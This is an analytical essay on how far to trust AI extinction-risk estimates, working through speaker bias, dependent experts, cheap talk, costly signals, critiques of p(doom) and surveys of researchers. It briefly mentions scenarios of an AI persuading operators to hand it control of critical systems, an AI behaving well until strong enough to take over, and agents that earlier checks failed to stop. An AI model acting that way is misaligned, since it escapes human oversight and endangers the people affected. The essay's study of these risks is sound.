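Suppose the speaker profits from alarm and would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.8 if it is not. The listener hears a warning in 45 of the 50 serious cases and 760 of the 950 others, so a warning raises the probability only from 5 percent to 45 ÷ 805, or 5.6 percent. The speaker may well be telling the truth, but would probably have given the same warning if the risk were not serious. A speaker who profits from calm might deny the danger with probability 0.7 if it is serious and 0.9 if it is not, so a denial lowers the probability from 5 percent to 3.9 percent.

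Each of these speakers could also have said the opposite:

| Speaker | Statement | Chance of it if the risk is serious | Chance of it if not | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 5% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | Warns | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Independent expert | Reassures | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Profits from alarm | Warns | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 5.6% |
| Profits from alarm | Reassures | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.6% |
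| Profits from calm | Warns | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Profits from calm | Reassures | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 3.9% |

A listener who takes an executive for an independent expert and raises their estimate to 14 percent should lower it to 5.6 percent on learning about the executive's shares. The listener has lost most of the evidence that the risk is serious but has gained no evidence that it is small. Similarly, someone who lowered their estimate to 2.6 percent after reassurance from a seemingly independent speaker should raise it to 3.9 percent on learning that the speaker invests in AI start-ups.

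The listener's final estimate depends mainly on their starting estimate. A person who began at 50 percent would be at 53 percent after the executive's warning. So a critic who says that Amodei is biased and concludes that the danger is negligible must already think so for some other reason. The warning would lower the estimate only if it were more likely when the risk is not serious than when it is. Even then the drop could be small. If the executive would warn with probability 0.8 when the risk is serious and 0.9 when it is not, the listener would go from 5 percent to 4.5. Klement thinks such anti-reliable speakers are rare.

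The calculation gives the same answer whether the executive is lying or has sincerely talked himself into the fear, because it uses only how often he would warn if the danger were real and how often he would warn if it were not. Someone who thinks a salary has shaped a researcher's beliefs therefore doesn't need to prove dishonesty to discount the warning, and proving it wouldn't justify a larger discount.

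Listeners seldom know how biased a speaker is. If the executive is equally likely to behave like the independent expert or like the speaker who profits from alarm, the warning has a probability of 0.75 in serious cases and 0.5 in the others, and the listener should move to 7.3 percent. Much of the argument about Anthropic's lobbying and Amodei's past is, in effect, about these probabilities. His sceptical remarks in 2013 are some evidence that he doesn't warn of danger regardless of what he knows, although he had no company to protect then.

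### Ten speakers with one bias

Critics and safety advocates both like to list the people who agree with them. If ten speakers who profit from alarm all warn, and the listener treats their warnings as independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.125 to the tenth power, or about 3.2. That raises a probability of 5 percent to about 15 percent, slightly more than one independent expert's warning would. But if the ten work for the same company, own its shares and would all give its view, the other nine would warn whenever the first did. Together they would then raise the probability to about 5.6 percent, the same as one of them would alone.

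Treating denials as independent also makes them look like stronger evidence than they are. Ten independent denials from people who profit when the public worries less about AI would lower a risk estimate of 5 percent to 0.4 percent. The investors who accuse safety advocates of helping big companies mostly hold stakes in AI start-ups and read one another's posts, so their agreement deserves much less weight than ten independent denials.

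Honest experts' opinions can also depend on one another, because experts have usually read the same papers and may share the same mistakes. If a listener treated ten experts who all warned as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios, the resulting probability would be 99.97 percent, which is too high to accept on the word of ten people. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines this problem for experts who have seen some of the same evidence.

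Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number is often very low. In a simple case, if *n* equally good experts each estimate the same quantity and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7 and a thousand are worth 3.3. This agrees with a rule of thumb in INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of the business school INSEAD, that ten similar experts may give no more information than two or three independent sources.

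Goldman illustrates complete dependence with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that counting them adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that dependent opinions sometimes add something. One reason to agree with him is that followers may choose their guru well. Anthropic's employees rely on the company's tests and share its interests, but some can check the results and would object if they looked wrong. Their agreement is therefore some evidence, though far weaker than the same number of independent opinions would be.

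### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. A p(doom) given in an interview comes close to this. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker who wants a somewhat different outcome. In their model, the speaker observes the exact value of some quantity and sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. The listener knows what the speaker wants and allows for it. Crawford and Sobel found that the speaker in effect reports only a range in which the value lies, and can convey more when the two have more similar goals.

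A version in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare shows why. Suppose the danger is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, and the listener wants the response to match it, so that a danger of 40 gets a response of 40. The speaker wants a response 10 points stronger. If the listener believed exact reports, the speaker would add 10 to every one. The listener would then start subtracting 10, the speaker would add 20, and the listener would soon learn nothing from exact reports.

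But the speaker can still truthfully say whether the danger is below or above 30. The listener responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the speaker wants a response of 40, halfway between the two, and so has no preference between the messages. Below 30 the speaker prefers the milder response and above 30 the stronger one, so the speaker has no reason to lie. If the speaker wanted a response only 2 points above the true danger, there could be as many as five ranges. If the speaker wanted 25 or more extra points, the listener could learn nothing from the message.

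If an executive has a stake in regulation, his p(doom) is best treated as a rough indication of risk. The difference between 15 and 25 percent may reflect only how strong a response he wants, but the message that the danger isn't negligible could still be informative. It would be uninformative if he wanted as much alarm as possible whatever the facts, because he would then always choose the most frightening message that people would believe. Critics who say that Anthropic cares only about getting a law that protects it from competitors are describing such a speaker. That description is probably too simple, since even a greedy executive shares his listeners' interest in not dying in a catastrophe.

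The model assumes a single exchange and a listener who knows how large the speaker's bias is. In the AI debate, people disagree even about which way speakers are biased, speakers have reputations to protect, and many people dislike lying even when they would face no penalty for it. The model still shows that a speaker's bias harms a well-informed listener mainly by limiting what they learn, rather than by deceiving them. An executive who had seen something dangerous in an unreleased AI system might be unable to convince anyone by talking about it.

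### Costly signals and statements against interest

Such an executive can be more convincing by doing something that an insincere person wouldn't find worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence explained the principle in 1973 with an example about education, which Koessler (2008) simplifies in the lecture slides *Strategic Information Transmission*. An able worker produces 3 and a less able one produces 1, but employers can't tell them apart. A course of study teaches nothing useful, and the effort it takes is equivalent to losing 1 in pay for the able worker and 3 for the less able worker, who finds it harder. If employers pay graduates 3 and everyone else 1, the able worker gains by studying, since 3 − 1 is more than 1. The less able worker doesn't study, since 3 − 3 is less than 1. The degree is therefore good evidence of ability.

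Employees who gave up shares to warn about AI sent a similar signal. A company's signals are harder to interpret. Anthropic's call for a law that could block its next model is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere executive wouldn't expect to gain from the same law. Delaying its own training while its rivals continue is better evidence, although a six-week delay is a small sacrifice for a company of Anthropic's size.

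The same standard applies to people who deny the risk. Investing in AI shows confidence in its profits, though an investor may cite it as evidence of confidence in its safety. Someone who privately expected a 10 percent chance of extinction could still invest, because the investment pays off if humanity survives and the financial loss won't matter if it doesn't. Accepting unlimited liability for severe harms short of extinction would be more convincing, and would cost little if those harms were as unlikely as the investor says. Sacks's preference for liability over licensing is only a small step towards this, since investors in a company normally can't lose more than they put in.

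A statement against interest is evidence for a similar reason. American courts usually exclude second-hand reports of what someone said, but they admit some statements that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. In the table, a warning from someone who profits when people think the risk is low raises the probability to 13.6 percent, the same as a warning from an independent expert. The signature of Meta's chief scientist on *Pacing the Frontier* is a fair example, given the company's campaign spending. Reassurance from someone who profits when people think the risk is high should be taken just as seriously. If a researcher who depends on grants from a safety foundation concludes that the danger is small, the listener's estimate should fall to 2.6 percent.

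To apply this test, a listener has to know whether the claim helps or hurts the speaker's interests. Alexander in effect reads Amodei's warnings as statements against interest, while Sacks reads the same words as lobbying. To settle this, they have to look beyond the warnings to what rules the company asks legislators for and what those rules would cost it.

Making a sacrifice for a belief shows that someone is sincere, but they may still be wrong. Klement's politician could lose all her donors and still be wrong about gun control. People have given up their savings because they sincerely believed prophecies that then failed. A researcher's resignation rules out lying for money, but the researcher may still have absorbed the fear of AI from friends and colleagues without good evidence.

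### Sincere people whom a company exploits

The "useful idiot" charge usually doesn't affect how far a warning should move a listener's estimate. Suppose Yoshua Bengio would warn with the independent expert's probabilities, 0.6 and 0.2, and a company later uses his warning to win a law that shuts out its rivals. The company's profit doesn't change how likely he was to warn in either case, so the ratio is still 3 and the listener should still move to 14 percent. The profit is, however, a reason to read the law closely.

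The estimate should change if the company also supplied the evidence that persuaded the advocate, as Anthropic partly did for Chris Murphy. A listener who had already read Anthropic's report and allowed for the company's interest should barely have changed their estimate after hearing Murphy, because he was mostly repeating the report. Companies only partly influence researchers like Bengio. Some of the main arguments about losing control of AI are older than the companies, but much of the evidence about how the newest models behave comes from the developers, since outsiders rarely get to test a model before its release. A developer could publish its most frightening results to encourage strict rules. It could also hide them to protect its sales, which would make a sincere advocate's estimate too low.

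A company can also mislead listeners without influencing any expert, by choosing which experts they hear. Of 100 independent experts with the probabilities above, about 60 would warn if the risk were serious and about 20 if it were not. In either case, a company could find ten honest experts to testify about the danger, or ten honest sceptics. A listener who didn't know how the company had picked the witnesses would learn almost nothing from their agreement. The useful figure is the share of all experts who are worried, so surveys matter more than lists of famous names.

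## Whether estimates of AI extinction risk can be trusted at all

Forecasters who have nothing to gain from an estimate may still lack a sound basis for it. On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Many critics attacked the figure rather than his honesty, including Wright (2026) in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. Some people who give such figures agree with the critics. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who offers one is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

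Two years earlier, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had made the fullest version of this criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using extinction forecasts, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, theory or a record of good judgement, and none of these works for extinction by AI. They don't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they accuse nobody of bad faith.

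### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents. Statisticians call those similar drivers a reference class. The choice of class might change a car insurer's estimate by only 20 percent or so, but it matters more in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015, yet forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

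People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by analogy with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The fate of animals may help us predict what would follow a loss of control, but not how likely that loss is.

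Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied the next month that many serious dangers lack a good reference class and that people still forecast them usefully. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The users' combined forecast was 34 percent on 15 December, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that a crowd can make sense of scattered evidence about a new situation. But it is one success, chosen after the outcome was known, and the forecasters knew of many earlier wars and could follow the movements of Russian troops.

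### Theory

Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids even though no one has seen one hit the Earth. They use observations of thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them judge how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests.

Nobody has a model of AI comparable to the asteroid model. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as many computations as a human brain, and then estimate when computers will be able to supply them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much less reliable than the asteroid model, and the method does not address whether people would lose control of such an AI.

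The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) have since tried another approach in *AI Survival Stories*, which lists the ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If powerful systems are built, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so a forecaster can estimate the probability that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four probabilities.

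The calculated risk depends heavily on the probabilities used. To take invented figures, if each of four ways of surviving has an 80 percent chance of failing, the risk is 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 6 percent, and at 20 percent, it is 0.16 percent. One contributor to an effective altruist forum multiplied probabilities for 11 claims and got 37.5 percent, then allowed for possible biases and cut the result to 3.38 percent. A year later the figure was 17.42 percent. Such a calculation helps identify where two people disagree, but its inputs are still guesses.

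### Judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster who relies on intuition still needs evidence or a theory, and has only avoided explaining it. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records argued about extinction for months, yet the experts' higher estimates were still at least a hundred times the forecasters' lower ones. Some participants imagined an AI that persuades the operators of critical systems to give it control, or one that cools the planet to make its computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they think anybody could have produced it.

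The spread shows that many of these people must be badly wrong. It doesn't show which ones.

Hickman defended the numbers as an improvement on words such as "negligible", which people interpret very differently. She imagined two people, one who puts the extinction risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. The first thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and the second thinks there is an 80 percent chance. If the attack happened, the first would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2 percent.

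The first person's change in estimate is inconsistent with their own numbers. Of 100 million possible futures, this person expects 100 to end in catastrophe and one million to include the attack. Even if every catastrophe came after an attack, the risk after an attack would be 100 in a million, or one in 10,000. So either the original estimate was too low or the reaction was too strong. The mistake supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have caught it if the person had gone from "very unlikely" to "rather worrying". However, a consistent set of numbers can still be wrong.

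### The forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's success on other questions does not justify trusting their estimate of extinction risk. They say that if someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. They add that even a long record is very weak evidence of how well a person judges rare events.

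They support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows the true probabilities too but never reports less than 1 percent, even when the truth is one in a million. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. A scoring rule gives them the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If an event happens, someone who gave it 50 percent loses 0.69 points, someone who gave it 1 percent loses 4.6, and someone who gave it zero loses infinitely many.

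F is the better forecaster, but under the logarithmic rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of a better score than G. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion. G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and usually not by much, so F's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is about 1/40,000 of a point per forecast, while luck changes individual scores by several tenths of a point. Luck averages out slowly, because shrinking its effect ten-thousandfold takes 10,000², or 100 million, forecasts.

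The number of questions is so large partly because F and G answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally wherever they agreed. About 140,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,400 if every question was about an event with a probability below 1 percent.

Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance and none happens, the forecaster was either wrong or lucky, because correct forecasts would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time. At 10 percent, about 30 events would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call a habit of overestimating rare events "simply empirically undetectable", and Hubinger's figure is outside the range their experiment covers. Their point about the aliens is harder to answer, because extinction can happen only once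 and skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to it.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford 2026) describes a new project that tries to narrow this gap, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Tetlock. AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can score the forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens. A good record on these would be evidence about the reliability of forecasts of the largest disasters if the same kinds of failure cause both. It would be weaker evidence about the risk from an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control.

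### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are inflated as well as unreliable. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe it too. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear great harm from it. Among safety researchers, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Forecasting as a hobby also overlaps with effective altruism, so people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take it up.

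These arguments for a selection effect are plausible, but they do not measure its size, and selection can also work the other way. A person who is convinced that AI will kill everyone may refuse to work on it, which leaves less worried people in the laboratories. Others avoid the subject, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits he did, partly because he feared discovering moral responsibilities he would rather not have (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

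In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out, since they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That may be a good rule for legislators, but it is a one-sided way to find out whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Their argument about scoring is weaker. They think an unsure forecaster should report a probability near the top of the plausible range, because the logarithmic rule penalizes a forecast of zero so severely if the event happens. Suppose the forecaster considers 10 percent, 1 percent and 0.1 percent equally plausible. The report with the best expected score is their average, 3.7 percent, which is well above the middle value. But 3.7 percent is also the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, so the forecaster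 hasn't exaggerated the risk. And since no one could apply the penalty after an extinction, a forecaster who cared only about a good score would report zero.

The 2022 tournament avoided this problem by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the organisers have since published the median answers, so future participants can do well by staying close to them. Estimates could then converge even if no one has learned anything new about AI.

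### Acting on a guess

Katja Grace, who has run four large surveys of AI researchers, accepts much of this criticism. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the surveys, she says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that they are often a better reason for urgent further study than for acting on the exact numbers. But she argues that governments have to guess, because rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on how much harm it will do. She would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

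Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that publishing a number gives a guess more authority than it deserves. They mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone a techno-optimist. In their account, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which politicians then turn back into vague fears. This is a good argument against giving politicians bare numbers, but officials still have to make decisions, and even without a number they will act as if the risk were large or small.

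Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations illustrate Grace's point. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, because restrictions are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection is sound, because ignorance about the size of a danger doesn't justify confidence that it is small or that a particular policy would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue, on grounds of liberty, that people should be free to build AI until someone gives a good reason to stop them, but that argument provides no evidence about extinction risk.

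Gowers says he is far too unsure to defend any position on the risk, so he wants more people to study it. He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since

Even a government with a reliable estimate would need to know which measures lower the risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations" and added that the effects of each policy are just as uncertain, including whether it would do good or harm. They think limiting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, might make a catastrophe more likely.

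The essay calls a risk "speculative" if further research could show that it is zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also classify catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as speculative. But the asteroid example shows that people can make a well-founded estimate of a speculative risk, so calling a risk speculative is not by itself an argument against estimating it.

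Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI which follows its instructions too literally will fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. The Hugging Face incident gives this view mixed support. Earlier checks had not stopped OpenAI's agents, but Altman paused training afterwards, which is roughly the kind of correction that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of cost-benefit calculations. Many of their proposals, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report accidents, would be useful whether the risk is large or small. They also want governments to cautiously encourage open models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Anyone who follows this last recommendation is relying on such an AI being unlikely or a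 long way off.

A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), warned policymakers against the "false comfort of prediction". It credited Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years up to 2026 with "eerily accurate" forecasts of the technology, but the essay's forecasts of social effects were mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor's own relative calm depends on companies and governments keeping AI under control, and if social effects are so hard to foresee, it must also be hard to foresee whether they will.

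That November they published a joint article in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and some of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, the forecast that Scott Alexander helped write. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides still disagreed about how much AI would transform the next decade. But without first agreeing on a probability, both accepted transparency rules, independent audits and keeping AI from running critical systems by itself.

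Evidence can address part of their disagreement. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, says the biggest disagreement is whether AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, until it can overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research should change both sides' views, even if nobody can measure the chance of extinction.

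By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were relying less on the weakness of the estimates. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argued that restrictions need a stronger justification when they respond to expected harm than when the harm has already happened. They conceded that schools, hospitals and power grids face a real risk from AI-assisted attacks, that limiting access to advanced systems might help for a short time, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their main objection was now the practical one that restrictions would gain little time, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

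### Credibility, friendship and money

When a number comes from judgement alone, listeners can judge it only by the forecaster's credibility. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, observes that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, assume it is an expert estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, writes that the figure sounds as if Hubinger knows something others don't.

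Attacks on motive are so effective because they work even when an estimate comes without data. People took Hubinger's number seriously because of his job at Anthropic, but that job also gives him a financial reason to favour the company. He offered no data that a critic could check for mistakes, so a critic can cast doubt on the number just by mentioning his employer. Critics can equally use LeCun's company to attack his statement that he has "zero concerns" about extinction.

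The charge of bias matters only if an unbiased expert's estimate of extinction risk would be informative. Critics who say that no forecaster has any basis for an estimate therefore add nothing by calling the estimates corrupt, because an honest 10 percent would be no more informative than a paid one.

In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) criticizes the "illusory objectivity" that charts and simulations give to prophecies, and compares AI forecasts to the computer models that predicted disaster from population growth in the 1970s. He then calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents" that record what AI companies want to build. But if companies are spending trillions of dollars to make a forecast of AI's abilities come true, that is a reason to take the forecast more seriously, though the result may or may not be dangerous.

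Narayanan and Kapoor attribute inflated estimates to social selection, meaning who enters a field and what its members reward one another for believing. Commercial interest is a different cause. It could raise the estimate of an executive who has never met a safety advocate, while social selection could raise that of an unpaid volunteer who owns no shares and whose friends are all worried. An estimate based on commercial interest should change when the person changes jobs. Someone under social influence would probably keep the same estimate even after selling their shares, as long as they kept the same friends.

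Both influences can affect the same person, and outsiders will find them hard to separate at Anthropic, where colleagues are often also friends and shareholders. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Proof that safety researchers treat a high p(doom) as a sign of belonging would not show that anyone had paid for it, and Anthropic's lobbying record can't explain why a professor with no stake in the company is afraid.

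## Whether estimates follow the forecaster's employer or funding

If commercial interest drove estimates of AI extinction risk, people who work in the AI industry should give higher figures than people who don't. Several surveys that roughly test this found almost no difference between respondents in industry and universities, but large differences between people who work on AI safety and AI researchers in general.

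### Researchers in industry and universities

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, conducted in 2024. Scott Alexander relies on that survey when he reports that more than half of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or higher. This may not be an increase, since between 41 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent in the 2023 survey, depending on the question's wording.

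The comparison by employer comes from that 2023 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They received 2,778 responses. Nearly all respondents answered one of three questions about extinction, which the researchers assigned at random:

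- 1,321 people gave a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.
- 661 people gave a probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause such an outcome. The median was 10 percent and the mean 19.4 percent.
- 655 people answered the first question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The median was 5 percent and the mean 14.4 percent.

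The median was 5 percent in both industry and academia. In another question, researchers considered the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Both groups gave a median of 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome, while industry researchers gave 12.75 percent to an extremely good one, compared with 10 percent among academics. If working in industry affected these answers at all, it seems to have made people more hopeful.

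The wording of the question affected estimates more than the forecaster's employer did. The median estimate was twice as high among people asked about AI destroying humanity through loss of control as among people asked about AI destroying humanity in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because loss of control is only one way that AI could destroy humanity.

Industry and academic researchers could have equal medians and still differ in their estimates, because people tend to give round numbers. Suppose 20 percent of each group answered exactly 5 percent. If 35 percent of industry researchers gave a lower figure and 45 percent a higher one, while 45 percent of academics gave a lower figure and 35 percent a higher one, both medians would still be 5 percent.

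"Industry" is also too broad a category to test the accusation. It covers researchers at chip makers, banks and start-ups, most of whom would gain nothing from a law that protected Anthropic or OpenAI. If one industry respondent in ten worked for a frontier developer and all of those answered 50 percent, the median for industry would barely move. The accusation is mostly about a few chief executives, and no survey of this kind can reveal their views. Some academics also depend on companies for money or computing power, so the comparison group includes people with commercial interests too.

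It is unclear whether self-interest would lead a typical AI researcher to give higher or lower estimates of risk. Most AI researchers benefit when their field grows, and a belief that AI might kill everyone could lead to rules that slow that growth. Of the researchers surveyed in 2023, 38 percent said that faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 percent said slower progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, but it would be odd for researchers to favour slowing or stopping development to protect their careers.

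The estimates also did not rise as the money at stake grew. In 2016, before Anthropic existed and before OpenAI had anything to sell, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median was still 5 percent in 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14 percent to 9 percent between those two surveys, even though the release of ChatGPT had made AI far more valuable. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but Grace and her colleagues found that researchers from the two original conferences had similar opinions to the rest.

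A University College London team with a very different outlook also found that concern about existential risk was about as common in industry as in academia. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted the replies by hand. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use, the most common answer. Karanam treats the result as a corrective to media hype and describes existential risk as an idea that grew out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology", so Karanam had no obvious reason to hide a difference that would have embarrassed the companies. But 3 percent of the replies is little more than 100 people, so the team could easily have missed a modest difference between the sectors.

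The low figure is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening.

Interviews give the best hint that researchers at the frontier developers hold different views from academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at universities and some at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would soon improve itself explosively. Twenty of the 25 thought that automating AI research was among the most severe and urgent risks.

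Commercial interest could explain why company researchers expected faster progress, since faster progress would make their shares more valuable. But they had also seen unreleased models, and people who expect explosive progress may be keener to join a company trying to achieve it. Twenty-five interviews are not enough to establish which explanation is right. However, the participants' most frequent concerns were that AI would concentrate power and that progress would speed up out of public view, and a company seeking friendly regulation would be unlikely to choose those as its message.

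### Who answered and who paid

Critics also object that people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer the AI Impacts surveys, which would cause non-response bias. Only 15 percent of the people Grace and her colleagues reached in 2023 took part, so the bias could be large.

Researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance made up 58 percent of respondents. If they were twice as likely to respond as the others, they would be about 41 percent of all the researchers invited. The median among everyone invited would then be below 5 percent, though a large minority would still be worried.

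Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions, because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace argues that such cases are too few to change the result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and each participant received $50, which gave unworried people a reason to answer too. About 95 percent of those who started the survey reached the end. About 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent,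 the share putting it at 5 percent or more would fall only from 58 percent to 49 percent. This calculation leaves out the much larger number who never opened the survey, but they could have known little about what it would ask.

Her best evidence comes from researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, including some who could not remember ever thinking about the subject. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 percent, so the figure does not depend on campaigners who were eager to respond. Groups that responded less often also did not always give lower estimates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher, but their median was 10 percent.

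Grace puts the response rate for the University College London survey at 4 percent. Anyone who rejects the 5 percent median because too few people responded has at least as much reason to doubt that survey's finding that only 3 percent worry most about extinction.

Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey. A result showing widespread concern suits a foundation that funds work on the problem. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that if she were trying to please a funder who wanted bias, it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce it. Although readers can't check her motives, they can check that her team registered its plans in advance, invited every author it could find instead of choosing experts, and kept nearly all the questions it had used since 2016.

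A funder's interests could still influence which questions researchers ask, and the choice of question can affect the headlines without anyone tampering with the answers. AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction, which led to headlines about extinction. Headlines about the London team's survey, which asked for people's greatest worry, said that researchers aren't worried about extinction.

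### Forecasters and experts

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts debated extinction risk with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

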